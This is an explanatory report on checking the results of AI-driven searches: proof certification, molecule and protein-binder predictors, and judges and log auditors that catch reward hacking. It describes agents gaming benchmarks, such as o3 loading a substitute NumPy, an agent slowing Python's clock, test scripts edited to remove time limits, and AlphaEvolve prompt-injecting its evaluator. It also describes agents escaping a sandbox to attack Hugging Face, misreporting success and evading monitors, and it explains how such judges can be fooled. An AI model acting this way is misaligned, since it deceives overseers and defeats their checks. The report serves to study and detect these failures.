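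The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (Naru News, 2026) reports that the Lean groups had not certified the generalised hypothesis as of 26 November. Outside checks did cover the generalised hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported on 21 November that all five theorems had passed compilation, the axiom listing, a full replay and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on. Rubinstein also scanned the source files for unproved assumptions.

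Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. A false report from the tool could in principle have misled them. But Rubinstein published the scripts so anyone could repeat the checks, and many other people's runs also support the certificate.

A shortened proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too. The shorter proof is much easier to recheck, and an error that depended on the first version's size would be unlikely to affect both.

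### Reading the statement

The part that people had to read was short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two small files contain the whole claim. Four of the five statements are in the release itself, and the fifth is Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. In that version, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because ζ is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

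*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof. Fixing a formal statement before the search starts gives the same protection as fixing hidden test cases in advance.

The statements about L-functions were new and needed their own reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause, removing conditions to see what changes. One condition limits the claim to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. A simple L-function shows why this matters. It adds up 1/nˢ over odd n only, and equals

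L(s) = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero at s = 0 and at regular intervals of about 9.06 in both directions along the imaginary axis, so all these zeros have real part 0. If the condition had been "at least 0", the statement would have been false, and a sound kernel would have rejected any attempted proof.

An error in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the statement had covered only zeros with real part greater than 1, it would have been trivially true, because L-functions have no zeros there. A short proof would then have passed every kernel and depended only on the standard axioms. Comparing the statement with a second file would not have caught the mistake if that file had copied it. Rubinstein's verification page prints the five theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the two hypotheses, so readers can check the statements for themselves.

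Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 assumptions. The guide does not yet prove any of them in full and relies on the Lean files for the missing parts.

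## Molecule design: second predictors and laboratory tests

Nobody can calculate exactly whether a drug molecule will act on a protein in the body, so a laboratory has to make the molecule and measure its activity. During the search, candidates are scored instead by a learned predictor, a statistical model trained on molecules that laboratories have already tested. The prediction is the proxy score, and the laboratory measurement is the gold-standard check.

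A programmer can repair a bug in a timing harness, but a learned predictor can be wrong about any molecule unlike those in its training data, and nobody can list these errors in advance. Many teams therefore check the top-scoring molecules with a second predictor before paying for laboratory tests. The second predictor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Three predictors of one property

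Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) based an experiment on this idea in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. They used public data on molecules tested against three drug targets, the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. For each target, they split the molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and it scores a molecule by the share of trees that classify it as active.

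| Score | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation score | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control score | First half, with a different random seed | Hidden from the search |
| Data control score | Second half | Hidden from the search |

If a molecule has a high optimisation score but a low model control score, the high score must come from quirks of the forest that produced it, because both forests learned from the same data. If only the data control score is low, the high score probably depends on which molecules happened to fall into the first half.

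Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of search ten times per target. One mutated and recombined molecules, another used a neural network that wrote them as text, and the third searched a numerical encoding of them. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the optimisation score rose faster than both control scores for every target and every search method. The data control score lagged further behind than the model control score, and sometimes fell while the optimisation score was still rising. Many of the highest-scoring molecules also contained chemical groups that are unstable or nearly impossible to make.

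Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting the predictor, and advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. Using control scores leaves only half of the data to train the predictor that guides the search.

### The gap was there before the search

The conclusion assumes that the three predictors agree about ordinary molecules, but Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) found in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that they do not. The researchers set aside 10% of each dataset before training, added close variants of these molecules to get smoother averages, and scored them all. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average for all three targets. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores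 (0.5 to 0.6) had data control scores below 0.2.

No search had produced these molecules, so a search that found ordinary molecules with an optimisation score of 0.55 should also get control scores below 0.2, even without exploiting anything.

Such disagreement is unsurprising given the datasets. The EGFR set has 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each forest was trained on about 18 active molecules.

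Langevin and colleagues then estimated the control scores to expect during a search. For each molecule the search proposed, they drew ten control scores at random from set-aside molecules with a similar optimisation score. The search's control scores never fell below the range that held 95% of these draws, so the existing disagreement could account for the whole gap.

They also repeated the searches with predictors that agreed from the start. For a fourth target, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. For JAK2, they doubled the number of trees and required each tree to base every prediction on at least three training molecules. The control scores then stayed close to the optimisation score. However, these searches also started from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database. The new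 starting point may explain part of the improvement.

This is a strong objection to reading a gap as proof of exploitation but, as Langevin and colleagues note, it does not rule out that searches exploit their predictors. Even in the repeated runs, where all three scores agreed, one search method produced implausible molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Predictors can agree on a molecule's score even when it has a defect that none of them learned to recognise.

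The reply also gives a user no reason to trust the optimisation score. It attributes the problem to the predictor instead of the search, but a score of 0.55 for an EGFR molecule is poor evidence of activity in either case.

### Working out the baseline

An auditor who wants to use control scores has to compare the gap after the search with the gap that already existed at the same optimisation score. Suppose a search returns 100 molecules, and the set-aside molecules give the following illustrative baseline:

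| Optimisation score | Average control score of set-aside molecules | Molecules from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 50 |

The search's average optimisation score is 0.78. The control score to expect without exploitation is

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.41,

so a gap of 0.37 needs no special explanation. If the 100 molecules have an average control score of 0.40, the raw gap of 0.38 looks alarming, but only 0.01 of it is new. If their average is 0.25, the raw gap is 0.53, and the excess over the baseline is 0.16.

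To judge whether 0.16 could be chance, suppose control scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 among molecules with the same optimisation score, and each baseline average rests on 25 molecules. The standard error of the excess is about 0.025, so 0.16 is more than six standard errors. If the 100 molecules are close variants of only ten, the standard error doubles to 0.05, and the excess is still about three standard errors.

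The 95% range that Langevin and colleagues used would not detect this. In the example, individual draws would mostly lie between about 0.06 and 0.76, so an average of 0.25 is well inside that range. Their plots compare each run's average with a range for individual molecules, so moderate exploitation could have gone unnoticed. Comparing each run's average with a range for averages is a much more sensitive test.

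The baseline also needs set-aside molecules that score as high as the search's results. For EGFR, the set-aside scores stopped at about 0.6, so there would be nothing to compare with a result of 0.9. An excess gap can also arise without exploitation. The search may have reached new kinds of molecule, for which the predictors had little training data and disagree more. Some of these molecules may really be active, and measuring them is the only way to find out.

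### Protein binders that reached the laboratory

Much of the recent laboratory evidence concerns binders, small proteins designed to stick to a chosen target protein. The evaluator is usually a structure predictor such as AlphaFold, which takes the sequences of both proteins and predicts how they fit together. Scores such as ipTM and ipSAE rate confidence in the predicted fit from 0 to 1. Designers treat high scores as a sign of binding, although the scores were not made to measure it.

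*Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) defines success by such scores and notes that they can also serve as the reward during a search. A success rate measured by the predictor that guided the search is only a proxy score. *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers* (2026) applied an AlphaFold-based filter to designs for an immune-system protein. None of 972 designs from a conventional method passed, compared with 42 of 50 from BindCraft, a program that adjusts its designs to raise AlphaFold2's confidence. BindCraft may well have produced better binders, and *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports laboratory success rates of 10 to 100%. But 42 of 50 is not an estimate of how many would bind, because BindCraft's designs would also pass more often if they were merely better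 at raising AlphaFold's score.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a test with far more measurements. Two of Anthropic's AI models ran design campaigns against 16 targets. They generated candidates with open-source programs, scored them with three structure predictors, improved the best and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs per target. Two outside companies made and measured the designs. One target clumped together and gave no usable data, which left 1,320 of the 1,440 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound. The rate was 25% when counting only the best-ranked design from each of 809 distinct backbones, so near-copies did not inflate it much.

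The scores did help to find binders. In the campaigns that covered most of the targets, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs on the lists. But the scores gave almost no warning of which targets would fail:

| Target | Median score from the three predictors | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 0.72 | 90 | 54 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 0.72 | 90 | 19 |
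| BBF-14 | 0.68–0.70 | 90 | 3 |
| 15-PGDH | 0.68–0.70 | 30 | 1 |
| MBP | 0.68–0.70 | 90 | 0 |

For MBP, a bacterial protein, a known binder tested alongside the designs did bind, so a faulty assay does not explain the failures. Among the 354 successes, higher scores were only weakly associated with tighter binding (rank correlation 0.16).

After the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh scored every design again with ten predictors, seven of which had not been used in the ranking score. The measure was average precision, which takes the share of designs that bound among those ranked at or above each true binder, then averages these shares over all the binders. A random order gives roughly the overall hit rate, here 0.31. The three predictors from the campaigns reached 0.52, and the other seven together reached 0.57.

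This does not show that the seven are better predictors, because every delivered design had already scored well on the first three, which left little variation in those scores to rank by. The same three did well on designs that the campaigns had not selected. On 3,532 designs from the public dataset behind *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath and colleagues, 2025), their combined score reached 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. A score becomes less informative about candidates once a search has used it to select them, which is a good reason to keep some predictors out of the search.

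The effect is clearer when scores are close to their maximum. *Rapid assessment of chemical complementarity of ligands for protein design* (2026) describes proteins redesigned to bind small molecules. The redesign continued until ipTM from the predictor Boltz-2 levelled off at 0.97 to 0.99. The laboratory tested 12 designs for five molecules. One bound its molecule very tightly, much better than the original design. Two others bound about as well as the earlier versions. The designs for a fourth molecule bound weakly, and none of the four for the fifth bound detectably. The scores were too close together to separate the best design from the failures.

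### How independent is a second predictor?

Think of each predictor's score as a sum of three parts:

first score = q + s + e₁ and second score = q + s + e₂.

Suppose the first predictor's score is q + s + e₁ and the second's is q + s + e₂, where q is the candidate's real quality, s is an error that both predictors make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each. Suppose also that these parts are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and that a search returns a winner whose first score is 6 points above average. On average, q, s and e₁ each contribute 2 of those points. The second predictor shares q and s, so its score for the winner is about 4 points above average. An auditor who sees the score fall from 6 to 4 may conclude that 4 points are real, but only 2 are, because comparing the scores reveals only the errors that the predictors don't share.

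Predictors trained on the same data can share the same errors. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies*, note that AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2 were all trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with the same cutoff date of 30 September 2021. Different teams wrote the programs, so one can expose an exploit that depends on another's quirks, but their agreement is much weaker evidence against a mistake that comes from gaps in the archive. The data control score has the same limit, because both halves of a dataset contain the same measurement errors and reflect the same chemists' choices of what to test.

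Predictors with similar training can still disagree widely. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied several predictors to a large set of laboratory-tested designs that had not been filtered with AlphaFold. Each predictor's top 1% contained largely different true binders, and few binders were in the top 1% for several predictors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the predictors capture complementary signals. A team that keeps only the designs on which predictors agree will therefore discard many good ones.

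Two predictors can find different binders and still pass many of the same non-binders, and these shared false positives are what matter in an audit. Suppose each predictor passes 10% of non-binders. Out of 1,000 non-binders, the first passes 100. If the errors are independent, the second also passes 10 of those 100. If the two pass-or-fail results have a correlation of 0.5 among non-binders, it passes 55. A team can measure this overlap on existing laboratory data before it starts a search.

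Liang and colleagues tested four predictors on 4,184 pairs of an antibody and its intended target. The most useful signal for ranking antibodies against the same target was confidence in the antibody itself, especially outside the loops that usually touch the target. One plausible explanation is that the predictors partly detect which antibodies fold well, whatever they are supposed to bind. A second structure predictor would probably do the same, which is another reason for caution.

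Confidence in the contact between the two proteins worked better for comparing pairs across different targets. But 94% of the pairs taken from papers and patents were binders, compared with 21% in another part of the data. A score could therefore do well across targets just by distinguishing the targets, even if it couldn't be used to tell which antibodies bind.

A second evaluator is more likely to make different errors from the first if it works on different principles. BindCraft applies this only in part. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes how BindCraft searches with the version of AlphaFold2 made for protein complexes, then checks designs with the version trained only on single proteins. Overath and colleagues went further by adding physical measures to the structure predictors' scores, such as the estimated energy of the contact and how well the two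 surfaces fit together. Across 3,766 tested designs, this improved on the predictors' scores alone.

Even a check as simple as counting amino acids, which requires no structure predictor, can help. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* (2026) found that designs from one method contained unusually large amounts of alanine, a small amino acid. The paper suggests that this left the contact surfaces poorly packed and limited binding, although the designs had passed the recommended computer filters.

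### Errors in the laboratory and what to test

A laboratory measurement does not share the predictors' training data, but it has its own errors. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, two companies measured the designs. One fixed each design to a sensor and washed the target over it. The other first attached the designs to part of an antibody and produced them in human cells. Neither company saw the other's results or the designs' ranks. They agreed on 1,099 (89%) of the 1,235 designs that both measured, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

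Some apparent binding was false. A change in the liquid can produce an abrupt step in the signal that resembles a response to the target. The second company therefore tested some designs against an unrelated protein, and a similar response there counted against the design. Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for combining the two companies' results after both had reported, which leaves some room for bias. But the rule had little effect on the total. It removed one of the first company's 336 binders and added 19 others.

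A positive result shows only that a design binds its target. Nobody determined the structure of any design or tested whether it changed what its target does, so a binder may attach differently than predicted and may be useless as a drug.

Most teams send only their top-scoring designs to the laboratory. That measures how many of the selected designs work but not whether the second predictor improved the selection. To measure that, a team can also test designs that the first predictor passed and the second rejected. Suppose 16 of 48 designs that passed both predictors bind, compared with 6 of 48 that passed only the first. The difference is 21 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, which is fairly good evidence that the second predictor helps. If both groups had bound equally often, the team could drop the second predictor.

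## Detectors that read the winning code

A program's source code often shows how it got its score. A search can write thousands of programs, far more than a person can read, so many teams have a language-model judge read them. The judge can notice that a program reached the right output in the wrong way, which a test that only compares outputs cannot detect. Judges miss faults that are not visible in the code, such as the register overflow in the carry-less multiplication kernel. They also raise false alarms, which can outnumber correct detections when exploits are rare.

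### HackDetector: comparing a patch with an expert's

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which a language model has to speed up a real software library. The model submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if the library still passes its correctness tests and gains at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe HackDetector, which looks for exploits among the patches:

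1. It assembles a case file with the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that distinguishes real improvement from gaming the benchmark.
2. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently. Each time it gives a verdict and a reason.
3. The majority verdict becomes the label. The share of readings that agree with it becomes the confidence score.

The expert's patch helps because it shows what a proper solution involves. In one task, the library has to check whether a list of row numbers is consecutive, because it can fetch consecutive rows much faster. The expert's patch compares every number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch compared only the first, middle and last, so it treated the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and returned row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never expose this error.

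Voting over repeated readings of a patch, as with a proof, does not remove systematic mistakes and can make them more likely. If a confusing patch gives each reading an independent 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. A confidence of 0.8 therefore means that four readings in five agreed, not that the verdict has an 80% chance of being right.

Shetty and Jain tuned the system by manually checking hundreds of the exploits it flagged. Such checks reveal false alarms but not missed exploits, and the article gives no rate for either.

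On average, HackDetector classified 30% of a model's attempts as exploits. Exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests stopped about two in five exploits. For OpenAI's o3, exploits that passed the tests made up 30% of attempts. In its most elaborate exploit, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up. The file loaded a different copy of the NumPy library, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

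Other verdicts depend on the rubric. GPT-5 was asked to speed up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers. Only 65,536 such numbers exist, so its patch calculated every answer in advance and looked up the one it needed. Shetty and Jain count this as an exploit because it speeds up only the case the tests cover and loses some of the function's normal behaviour. But the answers are right, and a user who needs only that case might be satisfied. The 30% therefore includes some overfitting and some disputable cases.

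### What a stricter speed requirement removes

Most exploits that passed the correctness tests were too slow to count as successes. With the 95% speed requirement, successful exploits fell to between 1% and 5% of attempts. Shetty and Jain conclude that most exploits rely on crude tricks that cannot match an expert's speed-up.

The remaining exploits make up a larger share of successes than of attempts. If a model succeeds on 25% of tasks, exploits in 1 to 5% of attempts account for 4 to 20% of its successes. Removing the exploits moved o3 from second to sixth place on the leaderboard and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

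A speed requirement also protects less against exploits in a search than on a benchmark, because a search keeps its fastest candidates and the exploits that meet the requirement are fast. An exploit that skips the work, as in Sakana's search, can meet any speed requirement.

### EvilGenie: four methods on the same programs

To compare ways of catching exploits, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the visible test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. It could change any of these files.

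They held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A solution that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one raised an alarm, as did any change to the test files. Language-model judges also read each problem and the final program. A person then reviewed the 27 flagged cases and decided which were exploits.

The reviewers counted stored answers and tampering with the tests as exploits. They put heuristic solutions in a separate category. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right.

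The table covers 308 solutions, with one from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 and one from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 for each problem. The paper reports 12 exploits among them, but the error counts for all seven judges add up only if there were 11, which also matches the paper's other tables.

| Method | Exploits caught, out of 11 | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 | 6 |
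| Detection of edited test files | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 5 | 2 |

The held-out tests wrongly flagged three honest programs, two that were too slow and one that missed an unusual case. The other three in that cell were heuristic solutions. Of the five exploits that these tests missed, three had also failed the visible tests because the agent had stored only some of the answers, so a search would not have returned them as winners. The held-out tests caught six of the eight exploits that passed the visible tests, so they would do better in a search than their results in the table. But three more heuristic solutions from Claude passed both sets of tests because the problem's test cases covered too little.

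Codex and Claude Code never edited the test files, but Google's Gemini CLI did in six runs. In five, it deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and the program was correct. In the sixth, it rewrote the script and removed the time limit, which the reviewers counted as an exploit even though the final program also passed the original tests. Comparing files reliably shows that an agent changed something, but not whether the change affected the result.

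The two exploits GPT-5 missed both involved a problem with a wrong answer in its test cases, which the agents had written code to produce. The judge received the problem and the program but not the tests, so the code may have looked like an ordinary mistake. HackDetector's case file includes the tests, which should make such exploits easier to recognise.

These catch rates are probably too high, because people reviewed the flagged solutions but only a sample of the rest. Exploits that every method missed may therefore not be among the 11. The counts are also small. Only four of the 11 exploits came from problems without faulty tests. GPT-5 caught all four, but a judge that catches half of all exploits would catch all four one time in 16.

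### When the task is at fault

In nine of the 154 problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem text. The three agents produced nine exploits in 27 attempts at these problems, compared with five in 435 attempts at the others. For some of these nine problems, a program that did not exploit the tests had almost no chance of passing. Several exploits on the same task are therefore a good reason to check the task before blaming the model.

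Faulty tasks also make the verdicts disputable. One test script required an exact number of decimal places that varied arbitrarily from case to case. An agent's program calculated the correct answer, then compared it with a list of known answers to decide how many digits to print. GPT-5 flagged this as an exploit, but the reviewers did not, because the program had solved the problem and stored only the formatting. Two of GPT-5's three false alarms were of this kind. Gabor and colleagues also note that an agent that repairs a faulty test to accept every valid answer may be doing something useful. A judge that can return "the task is faulty", as well as "exploit" or "honest", would send such cases to the person who can repair the test.

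Counting heuristic solutions as exploits changes the totals even more. GPT-5 classified 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as exploits, and the figure rises to 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the difference between GSO's 30% and EvilGenie's low rates is partly due to what each team counted.

### A judge inside the search loop

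HackDetector and the EvilGenie judges read finished work, but Vesper, the system behind the circle-packing runs of Ishibashi and colleagues, uses a judge during the search. The judge reads each program after the evaluator has scored it, and a program that it flags cannot be used as a parent for new ones.

The evidence that detection improves the search is weak. With the stronger model and the judge on, the best valid sums of radii were 2.63599 in one configuration and 2.63110 in the other. With the judge off, the best sum was 2.63599 in both configurations, after Ishibashi and colleagues discarded impossible scores above 3. They say that detection improved the stronger model's results, but these figures do not show it. The judge also used part of the budget, so the searches produced about a quarter fewer programs.

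One possible reason exploits did not ruin the unprotected searches is that Vesper draws 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs. In this task, an exact check for overlapping circles would also have removed invalid packings without a language model. A judge is more useful where no such check exists.

Once a judge decides which candidates survive, it becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can exploit its mistakes too. Suppose again that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores all honest work, and that the judge catches 98% of exploits. Then one candidate in 50,000 is an exploit that the judge misses. In a search over 10,000 candidates, the judge lowers the chance that the winner is an exploit from almost 100% to 18%, but over 100,000 candidates the chance is still 86%. These figures assume that the judge's misses are random. If it always misses one kind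 of exploit, every exploit of that kind survives and can become a parent of later candidates.

A program can also contain text that influences the judge, such as a comment claiming that someone has already verified the code. In the three-guards puzzle, AlphaEvolve's winning program used this kind of prompt injection on the models in its evaluator. An auditor can block the simplest version by removing comments before the judge reads the code. Held-out tests are much less vulnerable because they run the program instead of reading it.

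Training experiments show that models readily learn to satisfy a judge, as MiniMax's models did with their proof grader. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. When they scored each investigation separately and used that score as the reward, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with no hidden misbehaviour to keep false alarms low.

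A team that uses a judge in the loop should therefore keep a second judge, based on a different model, outside the loop to read the winning program. In Vesper, the judge was the same model as the weaker program-writer, so it may have flagged none of that writer's programs because it shared the writer's blind spots. With the judge off, the weaker model's top recorded scores stayed below 2.636, the best valid result, which offers some independent reassurance.

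### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 solutions, of which 200 are exploits. It catches 98% of the exploits (196) and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 legitimate solutions (490). Only 29% of the 686 alarms are real, and at ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 114 hours to review them all.

In general, if a share π of solutions are exploits and the detector flags a share t of exploits and a share f of honest solutions, the share of alarms that are real is

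πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 solutions, always with t = 98%.

| Exploits among the solutions | Real alarms | False alarms at f = 5% | Share real at f = 5% | Share real at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 499 | 4% | 16% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% | 92% |
| 30% | 2,940 | 350 | 89% | 98% |

A rate of 2% is realistic for ordinary agent work. METR found 18 exploits in 789 runs of GPT-5, or 2.3%, according to Gabor and colleagues. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in another 2% or so. The rate may now be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic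 models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the rate is falling, a larger share of alarms will be false even if the detectors stay equally good.

Human readers have the same problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) estimates that if 1% of research logs contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the logs its auditors flagged would actually contain it.

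The calculation changes for the winner of a search. In the earlier example with one exploit per 1,000 candidates, the winner of a search over 1,000 is an exploit 63% of the time. A flag from the same detector raises that chance to 97%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 3.5%. A team that cannot review hundreds of alarms can still run its detector on the few highest-scoring programs and take every alarm seriously. The calculation assumes that the detector recognises winning exploits as reliably as other exploits, which is less likely if a similar judge has already filtered the search.

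### AI auditors of agent logs

Detectors can also read the log of a run, which records the agent's commands and sometimes its written reasoning. To measure how well this works, METR (2025) built MALT, a set of 10,919 logs from software and research tasks. It contains 103 examples in which a model exploited a task without being told to, and 1,014 honest runs that people had checked. Most examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) came from models METR had instructed to sabotage their work.

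METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best detectors caught 87% of the exploits and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the detector made little difference for exploits, probably because an exploit also appears in the code.

Detectors sometimes missed obvious cases. One agent, asked to speed up a kernel, replaced Python's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed and described the trick in a comment. The detector, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and reported no timer manipulation.

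A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the exploits and around 80% of the sandbagging. A November 2026 OpenTools news article, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports catch rates of about 98% for exploits, with GPT-5 as the auditor, and 71 to 81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of alarms were real. A 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of logs contained an exploit.

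The 98% figure should be treated with some caution. METR had measured 87% for its best detectors, which also used GPT-5, so the result seems to depend on details of the test. METR had found many of its examples through keyword searches, unusual scores and automated classification, so exploits that are hard to notice are probably under-represented among them.

Results on simpler material are a poor guide to performance on logs. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 cases from six public datasets. For the four strongest models tested on all the datasets, the share of exploits caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two sets of multi-step logs, one of which was MALT, than on the other material. The six models wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of honest work. If 2% of solutions were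 exploits, a detector with a 35.3% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 5% of its alarms, even if it caught every exploit.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. The estimate comes from subtracting the expected false alarms. If a detector flags a share a of all solutions, the share that are exploits is

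(a − f) / (t − f).

In the example with 10,000 solutions, a is 6.86%, so the formula gives (6.86 − 5)/(98 − 5), or 2%. This is correct even though most of the alarms are false.

This works only if the team knows the false-alarm rate f precisely. If the team measures a rate of 5% on 1,014 honest runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%, and the estimated share of exploits would range from 3.4% down to 0.6%. Reviewing a random sample of the alarms gives a more precise estimate. If a person reads 100 of the 686 alarms and finds 29 real exploits, the share among all solutions is between about 1.4% and 2.7%, provided that the detector catches 98% of exploits.

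## Monitoring the sandbox and reading the run logs

A correct answer looks the same whether an agent worked it out or read it in a file. Reading the submitted code does not help if the answer is only a short string, or if the agent changed a test script and later restored it. The evidence is in the run log, especially if the log includes records from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

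Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for monitoring the sandbox and reading the run logs. In cybersecurity tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Records worth keeping

An agent's own list of commands is incomplete, because a single command can start a script that opens hundreds of files. The sandbox should therefore keep its own records and store them where the agent cannot edit them.

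| Record | What it can reveal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | The agent read a stored answer, a reference solution or a hidden test | A broad text search opened every file |
| Network requests | The agent downloaded a published solution or contacted a forbidden address | It was installing a library or reading documentation |
| Fingerprints of the scoring files, before and after | The agent changed the tests, the time limit or the scoring script | It deleted a script while tidying up |
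| Processes started | Another program did the work, or work continued after the timer stopped | A normal background service was running |
| Time measured outside the sandbox | The agent altered the timer | The sandbox was slow to start |
| Parent programs and full prompts | Which later candidates could have copied an exploit | Two candidates arrived at similar code independently |

A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and it changes if the contents change. One agent in METR's MALT collection slowed Python's clock, which the outside clock would have revealed.

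A log entry showing that an agent opened a file does not prove that its answer came from that file. A team can get stronger evidence by putting a distinctive wrong answer in a file that no honest solution needs. An agent that submits this answer almost certainly read the file. The decoy cannot detect agents that take answers from other places.

A sandbox needs a network log even if it is meant to have no network access. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark left their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Any outgoing connection from an offline sandbox is a reason to stop the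 run.

### Poolside: a jump on one benchmark

Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe an investigation at the AI company Poolside. One Monday, the team found that a training run of its coding model, Laguna M.1, had gained 20% over the weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. (If the 20% means percentage points, the earlier score was about 44%. If it is a relative gain, the earlier score was about 53%.)

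The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump. Better programming skill should raise scores on similar benchmarks too, so a gain on just one suggests a flaw in that benchmark.

The cause was easy to see in the logs. The agent had found the fix in the project's later history and studied it as a guide to the expected answer. Each task starts from a copy of a real project as it stood before its programmers fixed a particular problem, but the copies still contained the later history, including the fix. Someone had publicly reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before, and Adams and colleagues found versions of it in three related benchmarks.

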